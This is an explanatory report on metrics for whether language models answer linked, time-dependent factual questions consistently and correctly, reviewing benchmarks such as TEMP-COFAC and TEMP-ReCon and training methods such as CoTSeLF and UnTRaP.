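# Measuring whether language models give temporally consistent factual answers across linked time-dependent questions

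## Time-dependent facts, linked questions and the three scores

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to look up facts, and many facts are true only for a time. For example, Gordon Brown was prime minister of the United Kingdom only from June 2007 to May 2010. Researchers can measure whether a model answers questions about such facts correctly. They can also measure whether its answers about the same stretch of history are consistent with each other, which is possible even when the answers are wrong.

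### Temporal facts and validity periods

A temporal fact is one that holds only for a period or has a place in a dated sequence. It has five parts: subject, relation, object, start and end. Gordon Brown's premiership, for example, is recorded as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Gordon Brown, 27 June 2007, 11 May 2010). The time between the two dates is the fact's validity period. One record can be enough to answer many questions. *Can Language Models Serve as Temporal Knowledge Bases?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of François Hollande, president of France from 2012 to 2017. That record implies that he was president in 2015 and that he won an election in 2012.

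Dated questions need a rule for the day an office changes hands. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) records the history of an office as non-overlapping intervals that include their start date and exclude their end date, so only Brown counts as prime minister for 27 June 2007. A question that names just the year is still ambiguous, since both Tony Blair and Brown held the office during 2007. That paper keeps only the years in which one person held the post throughout, while *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) accepts every holder from the year as correct. The choice affects consistency as well as correctness, because a model that answers "Blair" today and "Brown" tomorrow has not contradicted itself if both are right for 2007.

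### One timeline, three questions

Linked questions are questions about one timeline whose answers constrain each other, so that some combinations of answers cannot all be true. Three British prime ministers are enough to show this. Blair took office in May 1997. Brown succeeded him on 27 June 2007, according to *The Rt Hon Gordon Brown*, a biography on the British government's website. David Cameron followed on 11 May 2010. Now put three questions to a model:

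1. Who became prime minister right after Tony Blair?
2. Who was prime minister right before David Cameron?
3. In what year did Gordon Brown become prime minister?

The gold answers, which the test's makers record as correct, are Brown, Brown and 2007. Suppose the makers also fix as background that exactly one person governed between Blair, who left office in 2007, and Cameron, who took office in 2010, and that everyone served a single unbroken term. The answers to questions 1 and 2 must then name the same person, and that person is Brown exactly when the answer to question 3 is 2007. Four outcomes are possible.

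| Outcome | After Blair | Before Cameron | Brown took office | Right answers | Can all be true together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Brown | Brown | 2007 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Consistently wrong | Major | Major | 1990 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Contradictory, partly right | Brown | Major | 2007 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Contradictory, all wrong | Major | Thatcher | 1990 | 0 of 3 | No |

The consistently wrong answers are all false, but they would all be true if Brown and John Major, the real prime minister from 1990 to 1997, had swapped places. More of the partly right answers are true, but together the three contradict each other.

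Answering "Brown" to question 1 and "Major" to question 2 is contradictory only given the background fact that one person came between Blair and Cameron. Without that fact, both answers would fit the sequence Blair, Brown, Major, Cameron. One answer would still be false, but the two would not contradict each other. Anyone who counts contradictions therefore has to say first which facts are held fixed.

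### The three scores

The three scores below apply to a test with N groups of linked questions. A possible list is a list of answers to one group's questions that could all be true together.

- Factual score: F = (single answers that match the gold answer) ÷ (all single answers).
- Consistency score: C = (groups whose answers form a possible list) ÷ N.
- Joint score: J = (groups whose answers form a possible list and all match the gold answers) ÷ N.

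If the four rows of the table were one model's answers to four such groups, F would be 5/12 (about 42%), C would be 50% and J would be 25%. The joint score counts a group only if every answer in it passes, so a group with two right answers out of three adds to F but not to J.

The practice of reporting all three scores goes back to work on undated facts. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave models several wordings of one statement with a blank in it, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". They measured consistency separately from correctness, so wrong answers could still be consistent. They scored consistency by comparing pairs of wordings. A fact with n wordings has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and a pair passes if both answers agree. A fact passed their joint measure only if the model answered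 every wording correctly.

They also scored a dummy that always outputs the most common object for the relation. It reached 100% consistency with 23.1% accuracy, while Google's 2018 model BERT-large reached 61.1% consistency with 48.1% accuracy. The dummy's joint score was also 23.1%, higher than that of three of the seven models in the study. A system can be perfectly consistent while ignoring the question, so a consistency score on its own is poor evidence of knowledge.

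### How the scores limit one another

If the gold answers are consistent with each other, a group of all-correct answers is also consistent, because the model's list equals the gold list, which is a possible list. J is therefore the share of all-correct groups, and it can never exceed C. A consistent group can still contain errors, as the swapped history of Brown and Major shows. C − J is the share of groups that are consistent but contain at least one error.

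Gold answers can contradict each other in practice. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short narratives and labelled every pair of events in each one with one of 13 time relations, such as "before", "overlaps" and "meets" (one event ends at the instant the other begins). In 32 of the narratives, these gold answers could not all be true. Every violation had A meeting B, B meeting C, and A meeting C. Blair's term meets Brown's and Brown's meets Cameron's, but Blair's cannot meet Cameron's, because Brown's lies in between. On those narratives, a model contradicts itself if it matches every gold answer and loses a mark if it gives the logically required relation. Sakhawat and colleagues repeated their main results without the 32 narratives and got the same ranking of models.

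Some metrics combine accuracy and consistency. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) counts a group as inconsistent if any of its answers is incorrect. When the gold answers are consistent, the resulting inconsistency rate equals 1 − J. This rate wrongly includes groups whose answers are incorrect but consistent with one another.

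For pairs of questions, the factual scores bound the joint score. Let F₁ be the share of pairs in which the model answers question 1 correctly, and F₂ the same for question 2.

- Upper limit: the pairs with both answers right are a subset of the pairs with answer 1 right, and likewise for answer 2. So J ≤ min(F₁, F₂).
- Lower limit: the share of pairs with at least one right answer is F₁ + F₂ − J, because adding F₁ and F₂ counts the both-right pairs twice. No share exceeds 1, so J ≥ F₁ + F₂ − 1. Where that number is negative, the floor is zero.

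These limits are wide. If a model answers each question in a pair correctly half the time, its joint score is 50% when the correct answers fall in the same pairs and zero when they fall in different pairs. The range can be even wider for longer groups. With k questions, the lower limit is the sum of the factual scores minus (k − 1), so ten questions at 90% each allow any joint score from 0% to 90%.

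In *Temporal Referential Consistency*, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025) asked models each question twice, once with an event as the reference point and once with a date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three worked examples in its prompt, was right on 36.4% of the event versions and 25.4% of the date versions. Given those scores, the share of pairs with both answers right must lie between 0% and 25.4%. The reported share was 19.2%, about twice the 9.2% expected if the two results were independent, so the model's successes fall largely on the same facts. Exactly one answer was right in 36.4 + 25.4 − 2 × 19.2 = 23.4% of pairs, and each of those pairs is a contradiction because both versions share one gold answer.

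### Three meanings of "temporal consistency"

So far in this report, "consistency" has meant only that a model's answers could all be true together. Papers about time and language models use the word, often in the phrase "temporal consistency", for at least three narrower properties, and a model's score on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Paraphrase agreement means giving identical answers to two rewordings of one question. *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses "temporal consistency" in this sense, for rewordings of questions about what came just before or after something. Bajpai and Chakraborty found this definition too narrow and extended it to questions that identify the same moment in different ways.

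Ordering consistency requires a model's answers to fit on a single timeline. Sakhawat and colleagues first check that the relation from A to B is the reverse of the relation from B to A, then that some set of intervals satisfies all the stated relations at once. Comparing answers two at a time would miss a cycle such as Blair before Brown, Brown before Cameron, Cameron before Blair, because any two of these statements are compatible. A model can also answer paraphrases consistently and still fail this test. For example, it might answer "yes" to both "Did Blair govern before Brown?" and "Did Brown govern before Blair?", however each question is worded.

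Arithmetic can show that a model's answers about dates are inconsistent, even without the correct dates. If a model gives June 2007 as the date Brown took office, May 2010 as the date he left and five years as his time in office, its answers contradict each other. *Time as Structure* (2026) applies the same kind of constraint to legal deadlines, where the number of days late must equal the filing date minus the deadline.

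*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses "temporal consistency" even more loosely, to mean that a model's answers change logically from year to year, whether or not they are correct.

### Language models as stores of dated facts

The scores in work from before 2025 are now only of historical interest because the models tested are long out of use, but the datasets and definitions are still current. This work began with undated facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could replace a database, and tested this with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object, and a model "knew" the fact if it could supply the missing object.

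Dhingra and colleagues added the year to each query in their dataset, TempLAMA, which holds 50,310 fill-in queries built from dated entries in Wikidata, a public database. For example, the correct answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. They described two ways ordinary training goes wrong. A model that meets conflicting statements without their dates may end up with low confidence in all of them, which they called averaging. It may also fail to memorise periods that few documents cover, which they called forgetting. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) uses TempLAMA to study how the year in a question steers four current open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards one of several stored answers. It covers only facts that the model gets right for at least two years with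 different answers, so its results explain how models answer correctly, but not how often they do so.

LAMA-TK, the dataset of Zhao and colleagues, gives the start and end of the period in which each fact was true. It contains 639,000 facts, from which they made 2.48 million statements with one item blanked out. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, to memorise these statements, and the best version could recite 86%. In a further experiment, the models learned 100,000 facts about office-holders almost perfectly, in the form "held the position from 2009 to 2017". But when asked in new words for the year a person won or left the office, the 12-layer model was right 12% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it had learned to infer each date in the sentence from the other. When they deleted the other date throughout training, the figure rose to 49%, but the model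 could no longer match the start of a term to its end. LAMA-TK has no before-and-after questions, so it can't test whether a model's answers fit a single timeline.

Later tests include the reference point in the question. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese benchmark, traces this development through TimeQA (2021), whose questions state a time, and TempReason (2023), whose questions may name another event instead. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 chat models about the same facts in two forms, one giving a single date and the other a period. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 71.95% with single dates and 75.81% with periods. By the limits above, it may have answered both forms correctly for anywhere from 47.8% to 72.0% of the facts. Narrowing that range requires scoring the two answers about each fact as a pair.

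## Different wordings of one question: TEMP-COFAC

The simplest set of linked questions is one question in several wordings. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of such sets for undated facts. It has 328 sentence templates, such as "X was born in Y", covering 38 relations with about nine wordings each. They scored consistency only on the 31 relations that allow a single correct object, because two different answers can both be right for a relation like "shares a border with". They also made each model choose among the objects that occur in the data for that relation, which makes agreement easier.

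Bajpai and colleagues extended this test to sentences about what came just before or just after something. They named the task TeCFaP (Temporally Consistent Factuality Probe) and the dataset TEMP-COFAC. Each sample is an unfinished sentence that names one member of a sequence, and the model must complete it with the previous or next member.

### The data

Bajpai and colleagues use the band Linkin Park as their running example. It released *Hybrid Theory* in 2000, *Meteora* in 2003 and *Minutes to Midnight* in 2007. A forward question asks for the next release, as in "Linkin Park released Hybrid Theory just before ___" (*Meteora*). A backward question asks for the previous one, as in "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after ___" (*Hybrid Theory*). The labels are easy to mix up because forward questions contain "before" and backward questions contain "after". The researchers used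 the paraphrasing tool QuillBot to produce eight wordings for each direction.

A band and the act of releasing form one "subject-relation pair". TEMP-COFAC has 66 of these, including the Oscar for best picture and the hosts of football's under-17 World Cup. Each pair has a sequence of 2 to 16 entries, and the 700 entries date from 1526 to 2022. A sequence of n entries has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the 66 sequences have 700 − 66 = 634. Each neighbouring pair yields one forward and one backward question, each in eight wordings, so the dataset has 634 × 16 = 10,144 samples, which are scored in 1,268 groups of eight.

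Reviewers who checked samples of the data rated it 4.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.86 for whether two wordings meant the same thing. Some wordings are awkward, such as one of the eight for the Oscar, "The Departed won the best picture academy award succeeded by ___". The Linkin Park templates also use "released" without specifying "studio album", although the band released a remix album, *Reanimation*, in 2002. A model that names *Reanimation* as the release just before *Meteora* is arguably right but is marked wrong. If it names *Reanimation* for some wordings and *Hybrid Theory* for others, its consistency score also drops.

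### Three metrics

The first metric, temporal factuality, gives partial credit. Bajpai and colleagues define it as the ratio of consecutive matching words between the model's answer and the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Minutes to Midnight" and the model stops after "Minutes to", the answer scores two thirds, assuming the ratio is over the length of the gold answer. This is fair to a model that stops early, but it also gives credit for some plainly wrong answers, such as "Iron Man 2" when the gold answer is "Iron Man 3", because two of the three words match. Temporal factuality can therefore be higher than the factual score F, which counts only full matches.

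The second metric, temporal consistency, is the share of pairs of wordings whose answers agree, as in ParaRel. Eight wordings make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. The metric compares answers as text after light cleaning, such as removing articles, so "Meteora" and "the album Meteora" may count as a disagreement.

The third measure, temporally consistent factuality, is a composite. A group gets its factuality score if all eight answers are identical and zero otherwise. This is close to the joint score J, except that eight identical half-right answers get half a mark.

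A single wrong answer can give the three metrics different values. Suppose seven wordings get the right answer and the eighth gets a wrong one that shares no words with it. Factuality is 7/8, or 87.5%. The seven right answers form 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 matching pairs, and the seven pairs that include the wrong answer don't match, so consistency is 21/28, or 75%. The composite is zero. Other splits give the following values.

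| How the eight answers split | Matching pairs | Consistency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight the same | 28 of 28 | 100% | Full credit if right |
| Seven and one | 21 of 28 | 75% | 0 |
| Six, one and one | 15 of 28 | 54% | 0 |
| Four and four | 12 of 28 | 43% | 0 |
| All different | 0 of 28 | 0% | 0 |

An all-or-nothing score also depends on the number of wordings. A model that gets each wording right 95% of the time, independently, gets every wording right in 90% of groups of two, 66% of groups of eight, and 36% of groups of twenty. ParaRel has 2 to 20 wordings per relation, so its strict scores for different relations are not directly comparable. TEMP-COFAC avoids this problem by always using eight wordings.

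### Scores from 2024

Bajpai and colleagues tested six open models without giving examples in the prompt or restricting the words a model could use. The models' scores are now useful mainly for showing how the metrics behave.

| Model | Temporal factuality | Temporal consistency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 3.63% | 64.87% | 1.48% |
| Falcon 7B | 2.99% | 41.52% | 1.08% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.48% | 13.28% | 0% |
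| LLaMA 13B | 1.11% | 15.65% | 0.20% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.95% | 22.34% | 0.08% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1.13% | 13.34% | 0.09% |

GPT-J was by far the most consistent model, but its answers were almost always wrong. On backward questions, 66.29% of its answer pairs matched, and it scored 6.88% for factuality. On forward questions, its factuality fell to 0.37%, while its consistency barely changed, at 63.46%. LLaMA 7B scored higher for factuality than LLaMA 13B, but none of its credit came from groups in which all eight answers agreed.

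Part of the low factuality comes from the format, because a prompt like "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after" can continue in many sensible ways that don't name an album. To address this, Bajpai and colleagues ran a second version in which the model could use only words from the sequence's own entries. The best composite score in that version, from LLaMA 13B with two worked examples in the prompt, was still only 3.51%.

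With the vocabulary open again, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised LLaMA 13B's factuality by 7.01 percentage points, its consistency by 18.22 and its composite by 1.76. Some of this gain may come from copying, because the examples are drawn from the same sequence as the question. In the paper's sample prompt, the example completes "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after" with "Hybrid Theory", and the question asks what came just before *Minutes to Midnight*. The answer, *Meteora*, already appears in the example. The examples also show that the reply should be an album title, which would raise agreement even in a model that had learned nothing about the order of the albums.

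Bajpai and colleagues tested the stronger commercial models of the time on 100 randomly chosen samples. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 36% on factuality and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 20%. With so few samples, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The researchers reported no consistency scores for these two models, since 100 scattered sentences contain too few pairs of wordings to compare.

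### Paraphrase agreement in later models

Later work on undated questions gives some indication of how stronger models perform. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks of meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings, but only 25.0% correctly in every wording. The average barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

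In 29.7% of GPT-4.1's groups, the answers received at least two different grades out of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". This test is looser than TEMP-COFAC's because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect" and so as agreement, which means the true share of groups with differing answers must be at least 29.7%. A model can also do well on this measure by leaving most questions unanswered. Llama 3.1 8B left about 95% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 0.9% right, and only 4.2% of its groups had mixed grades.

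Agreement is still some evidence of truth. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, averaging over 16 models. On SimpleQA, given one right and one wrong answer, paraphrase agreement was higher for the right one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But as an estimate of the probability that an answer was right, the level of agreement was off by 41 percentage points on average. On a multiple-choice statistics test, agreement was higher for the right answer only 55% of the time.

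There is some dispute over what it means when a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model may hold the fact but can't state it reliably. Faghih and colleagues take a similar view, and use the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording as an approximate ceiling on what a model knows. On ParaRel, BERT-large answered 65.7% of questions correctly in at least one wording and 29.5% in every wording. But guessing can produce the same pattern. A model that guesses at random among ten candidates, independently for each of eight wordings, is right at least once for 57% of questions, so success on one wording out of eight is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few plausible answers.

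### Training for agreement: CoTSeLF

Elazar and colleagues, who built ParaRel, had already shown that training a model only for agreement can make it less accurate. They first trained BERT-base to bring its predictions for different wordings closer together, alongside its usual fill-in-the-blank training. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%, and the joint measure from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they dropped the fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9% and the joint measure to 9.1%.

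Bajpai and colleagues took a less direct route with a method they call CoTSeLF (Consistent-Time-Sensitive Learning Framework), which has two stages. In the first, the model learns two tasks from worked examples. One is to complete before-and-after sentences, with a shuffled list of the sequence's entries in the input. The other is to say whether two sentences are paraphrases. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward is

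R = (1 − α) × R_time + α × R_paraphrase, with α = 0.66.

R_time is 1 when the model gives a correct completion, and R_paraphrase is 1 when it correctly judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. Both are otherwise 0. About two thirds of the weight is therefore on recognising paraphrases. The reward does not compare the model's answers to two wordings of a question, so any gain in consistency must be indirect.

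A second version of the reward also depended on how far off a wrong completion was. If the correct album is third in a list of seven, the penalty is 1/4 for naming the fourth and 3/4 for naming the sixth. This version did slightly worse than the simple one on all three metrics.

The test used subject-relation pairs that the model had not seen in training. The paper reports 46 training pairs and 26 test pairs, which adds up to 72 instead of 66. A test set of 20 would fit both the total and the stated share of 30%. The scores below are for LLaMA 13B, averaged over three runs. The comparison method, TSRL, is an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards only correct completions.

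| Training | Temporal factuality | Temporal consistency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 16.31% | 0% |
| Sentence completion, without the list | 11.53% | 25.08% | 2.59% |
| Sentence completion, with the list | 16.87% | 34.39% | 1.75% |
| The same, then TSRL | 16.60% | 33.23% | 2.28% |
| Both tasks, with the list (CoTSeLF's first stage) | 18.17% | 36.60% | 3.33% |
| Full CoTSeLF | 18.72% | 36.88% | 4.34% |

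Full CoTSeLF scored higher than TSRL by 2.12 percentage points in factuality, 3.65 in consistency and 2.06 in the composite. Bajpai and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 12.7%, 10.9% and 90.4%. The last figure is large because TSRL's composite score was only 2.28%. If the test set held 30% of the 1,268 groups, or about 380, a gain of 2.06 points corresponds to full credit on roughly eight more groups. The paper gives a p-value of 0.003 for each gain, calculated from three training runs. This suggests that the gains do not come from chance differences between runs, but it does not establish whether they would also appear on another few dozen sequences.

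Most of the improvement in factuality and consistency came from the first stage. Reinforcement learning then added 0.55 points to factuality, 0.28 to consistency, and 1.01 to the composite.

The two rows for sentence completion alone show that the composite can't be calculated from the other two scores. Adding the list raised factuality by more than five points and consistency by more than nine, yet the composite fell from 2.59% to 1.75%. This would happen if many groups went from scattered answers to six or seven matching ones while a few unanimous groups each gained one stray answer. Whether the list helped depends on whether the user needs most wordings to work or all of them.

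The metrics diverge in a different way in one group of answers that the paper prints as a success for CoTSeLF. The question is which film won the best-picture Oscar just after *The Departed*, and the gold answer is *No Country for Old Men*. The TSRL model gave the gold answer once, *The Reader* once, and a cut-off form of *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* six times. The CoTSeLF model gave the gold answer six times, *The Artist* once and *The Departed* once. Each model gave six identical answers and two unmatched ones, so each had 15 matching pairs out of 28 and a composite of zero. By the paper's own pair count, only factuality improved, though Bajpai and colleagues describe the change as a substantial improvement in both consistency and factuality.

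### Forward and backward answers never meet

One of the CoTSeLF model's stray answers was that *The Departed* won just before *The Departed*, which is impossible. The consistency metric counts this only as a mismatch with the other seven answers. If all eight had been "The Departed", the group would have scored 100%.

This is because the metric compares two answers only if they concern the same named item and the same direction. Suppose a model completes all eight forward wordings of "Linkin Park released Hybrid Theory just before ___" with "Meteora", and all eight backward wordings of "Linkin Park released Meteora just after ___" with "Minutes to Midnight". Its temporal consistency is 100% in both directions. But the forward answers put *Hybrid Theory* immediately before *Meteora*, and the backward answers put *Minutes to Midnight* there, which cannot both be true. A model could even get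 a perfect score while placing albums in a circle, each just before the next.

The metric therefore measures paraphrase agreement, not ordering consistency. It also does not detect the reversal curse, in which a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other, although separate factuality scores for the two directions may give some indication of it.

In one analysis of ten subject-relation pairs, Bajpai and colleagues compared the effect of rewording a sentence with the effect of reversing its meaning. They measured how far a model's next-word probabilities shifted between two sentences using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. For LLaMA 13B without extra training, the average shift was 2.47 between two paraphrases and 2.48 between a "before" sentence and an "after" sentence about the same item, so reversing the meaning changed the model's predictions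 about as much as rewording did. After CoTSeLF, the figures were 2.96 and 3.15. The gap had widened, as the researchers wanted, but the predictions for paraphrases had also moved further apart.

The dataset would support a real ordering check without any new questions. If a model answers the forward question about X with Y, it should answer the backward question about Y with X. TEMP-COFAC contains a backward question for every entry except the first in each sequence, so the check works even when Y is the wrong answer, as long as Y is one of those entries. The check also requires each item to occur only once in its sequence, a condition the dataset's makers imposed when they chose the events. The data can't support a check against calendar dates, because the questions identify each moment only by a neighbouring event. Bajpai and Chakraborty added dates in their follow-up dataset, TEMP-ReCon.

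## One moment named by date or by event: TEMP-ReCon

The historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked for Valparaiso University and then for Concordia Seminary. Bajpai and Chakraborty ask models two questions about him: "Which employer did Jaroslav Pelikan work for right before January 1949?" and "Which employer did Jaroslav Pelikan work for right before Concordia Seminary?" In their records, he joined the seminary in January 1949, so the gold answer to both is Valparaiso. Unlike TEMP-COFAC, which changes the wording around a fixed reference point, TEMP-ReCon changes the reference point from an event to a date.

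### From TempReason to question pairs

The questions come from TempReason, which Tan, Ng and Bing (2023) introduced in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*. They took dated facts from a November 2022 copy of Wikidata, covering ten relations such as employer, sports team and head of government. They put the facts about each subject in time order, kept sequences of at least three, and wrote before-or-after questions about neighbouring facts. The test portion has 5,397 facts about 1,000 subjects, or roughly 4,400 neighbouring pairs, and 4,426 before-or-after questions. With about one question per pair, most pairs seem to be covered in only one direction, which leaves little scope for checking forward answers against backward ones.

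Bajpai and Chakraborty turn each question into a pair in three steps:

1. They insert "right" in front of "before" or "after", so that only the immediate neighbour counts. This is the event version.
2. They look up the dates of the named event in TempReason's facts.
3. They replace the event with its start date in a "before" question, or its end date in an "after" question. This is the date version.

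In a question about the footballer Manuel Hartmann, for example, "right after TuS Koblenz" becomes "right after January 2010", and the gold answer to both versions is his next club, FC Ingolstadt 04. The researchers also machine-translated the questions into French and Romanian.

### Deviation, consistency and the joint score

For each of M pairs, let d be the model's answer to the date version, e its answer to the event version, and g the gold answer. F_date and F_event are the factual scores on the two versions.

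- Deviation: D = F_date − F_event. A negative value means that the model did worse with dates.
- Consistency score: C = (pairs in which d = e) ÷ M.
- Joint score: J = (pairs in which d = e = g) ÷ M.

Two answers count as equal only if their text matches. The table shows the English results with three plain worked examples in the prompt. Its last column, C − J, is the share of answers that are consistent but wrong.

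| Model | Event version right | Date version right | Consistency | Joint | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B | 1.35% | 0.65% | 38.84% | 0.23% | 38.61% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.59% | 0.88% | 14.21% | 0.41% | 13.80% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.27% | 3.29% | 18.53% | 1.81% | 16.72% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 7.95% | 5.01% | 26.77% | 2.76% | 24.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 25.4% | 33.8% | 19.2% | 14.6% |

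Bloomz, an open multilingual model, was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro but almost always wrong. Its answers matched on about 1,719 of the 4,426 pairs, but only about ten of those matches were correct, compared with more than half of Gemini's. Bajpai and Chakraborty ran the commercial models on a random 1,000 pairs to save money, so Gemini's consistency score has a margin of error of about three points. Bloomz scored five points higher, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

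The paper doesn't explain the Bloomz result. The two questions in a pair differ in their last few words, and the model may have ignored those words and named whatever it most associates with Pelikan. The dummy model that Elazar and colleagues tested similarly ignored the whole question.

For this reason, better prompts can lower consistency. When the researchers gave LLaMA 3.1 8B examples that resembled the question, each with its reasoning written out, the joint score rose from 2.76% to 10.42%. Consistency fell from 26.77% to 23.32% because the consistently wrong share dropped by more than the joint score rose, from 24.01% to 12.90%. Bloomz's consistency fell further, from 38.84% to 12.36%, while its joint score rose from 0.23% to 2.42%. For both models, choosing a prompt by consistency alone would have meant picking the one with the lower joint score. Gemini improved on both measures, reaching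 42.2% on consistency and 29.0% on the joint score.

The scores cover only the names that a model gives, but its explanations can also contradict each other. Bajpai and Chakraborty asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 four questions about the football club Legia Warsaw. Edmund Zientara coached the club from July 1969 to July 1971. The model named him as the coach both right before July 1969 and right after July 1971. In explaining its four answers, it dated his time as coach to 1978–1980, 1971–1972, 1985–1987 and 1968–1969.

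### Why equal accuracy is not consistency

Deviation compares a model's average scores on the date and event versions of the questions. A model that treats dates and events alike should score equally on both, but a model can also score equally while giving different answers to the two versions of a question. On the Romanian questions with plain examples, LLaMA 3.1 8B got 2.28% of date versions and 2.32% of event versions right, a deviation of −0.04 points, but its answers matched on only 8.65% of pairs.

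The definitions explain how this can happen. F_date is J plus the share of pairs with only the date version right, and F_event is J plus the share with only the event version right. J cancels in the subtraction:

D = (only date version right) − (only event version right).

The Romanian joint score was 0.77%, so those two shares were 1.51% and 1.55%. Each of these pairs is a contradiction, but the two kinds offset one another almost perfectly. Pairs with two wrong answers don't enter the deviation at all, and in 88.3% of the Romanian pairs the model gave two different wrong answers. (The translation may account for some of these errors. A sample French prompt in the paper asks what position a politician held "devant le député", which means "in front of the member of parliament".)

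Deviation also makes weak models look better than they are, because it can't be larger than the higher of the two factual scores. With plain examples, Bloomz could not have deviated by more than 1.35 points. Gemini had the widest gap of any model tested, −11.0 points, but also the highest joint score. GPT-4, with no examples in its prompt, had a joint score of 9.6%, over three times that of the best open model with plain examples, yet Bajpai and Chakraborty describe its deviation of −6.4 points as the worst performance in the study.

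### UnTRaP: training on crossed explanations

To make answers more consistent, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on explanations as well as answers. They call the method UnTRaP (Unifying Temporal Reasoning Pathways). It crosses the two forms of reference:

- For the date question, the explanation goes through the event. Pelikan worked for Concordia Seminary from January 1949, and right before Concordia Seminary he worked for Valparaiso.
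- For the event question, the explanation goes through the date. Pelikan worked for Concordia Seminary from January 1949, and right before January 1949 he worked for Valparaiso.

Training minimises

L = −Σ [log P(g, event explanation | date question) + log P(g, date explanation | event question)],

so the model learns to produce the gold answer together with the explanation that uses the other kind of reference. In the sample training text the answer comes first and the explanation follows it, after the word "because". A model trained this way names an employer before it writes any reasoning, so the explanation can't help it work out the answer on the spot. Any benefit has to come from what training changed inside the model.

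The baselines in the table include TSRL, Tan and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, which rewards the right answer and penalises answers from another period of the same sequence. They also include CoTSeLF, the earlier method that trains models to recognise paraphrases.

| Method, on LLaMA 3.1 8B | Event version right | Date version right | Consistency | Joint | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
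| Prompt with similar examples and reasoning, no training | 17.84% | 13.51% | 23.32% | 10.42% | 12.90% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 13.30% | 11.99% | 32.99% | 8.40% | 24.59% |
| The same, then TSRL | 14.03% | 11.54% | 33.57% | 8.20% | 25.37% |
| CoTSeLF | 9.69% | 8.54% | 25.94% | 4.70% | 21.24% |
| UnTRaP | 17.30% | 16.85% | 42.63% | 13.67% | 28.96% |

UnTRaP has the best consistency and joint scores. Bajpai and Chakraborty report that it beats TSRL, which they treat as the best baseline, by 9.06 points in consistency and 5.47 points in joint score. But the strongest baseline on joint score is the untrained model with a good prompt, which UnTRaP beats by 3.25 points. UnTRaP beats that same baseline by 19.31 points in consistency, but 16.06 of those points are agreement on wrong answers. CoTSeLF did worse than ordinary fine-tuning here, so training a model to recognise equivalent questions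 did not help it answer them the same way.

The researchers also trained a one-sided version on only the date questions and their explanations. Consistency fell to 12.99% and the joint score to 7.14%. Deviation moved only from about −0.4 to −1.61 points, which the paper treats as no significant change, so deviation alone would have shown almost no sign of the 30-point drop in consistency.

This ablation shows that training on one form of question is not enough. It is weaker evidence that crossing the explanations helps, because the one-sided model had half as many examples and none in the event form. Ordinary fine-tuning used both forms without any explanations and reached 32.99%, two thirds of the way from the one-sided model to UnTRaP. The paper lacks a cleaner control that trains on both forms with uncrossed explanations, in which the date question gets the explanation that goes through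 the date.

Questions about positions held make up 21% of the test set but about 70% of the pairs that UnTRaP got right in both versions. Its joint score was 45.81% on these questions and about 5% on everything else. On questions about football and other sports teams, its two answers matched in 35.76% of pairs, but both were correct in 0.34%, or about three of 892.

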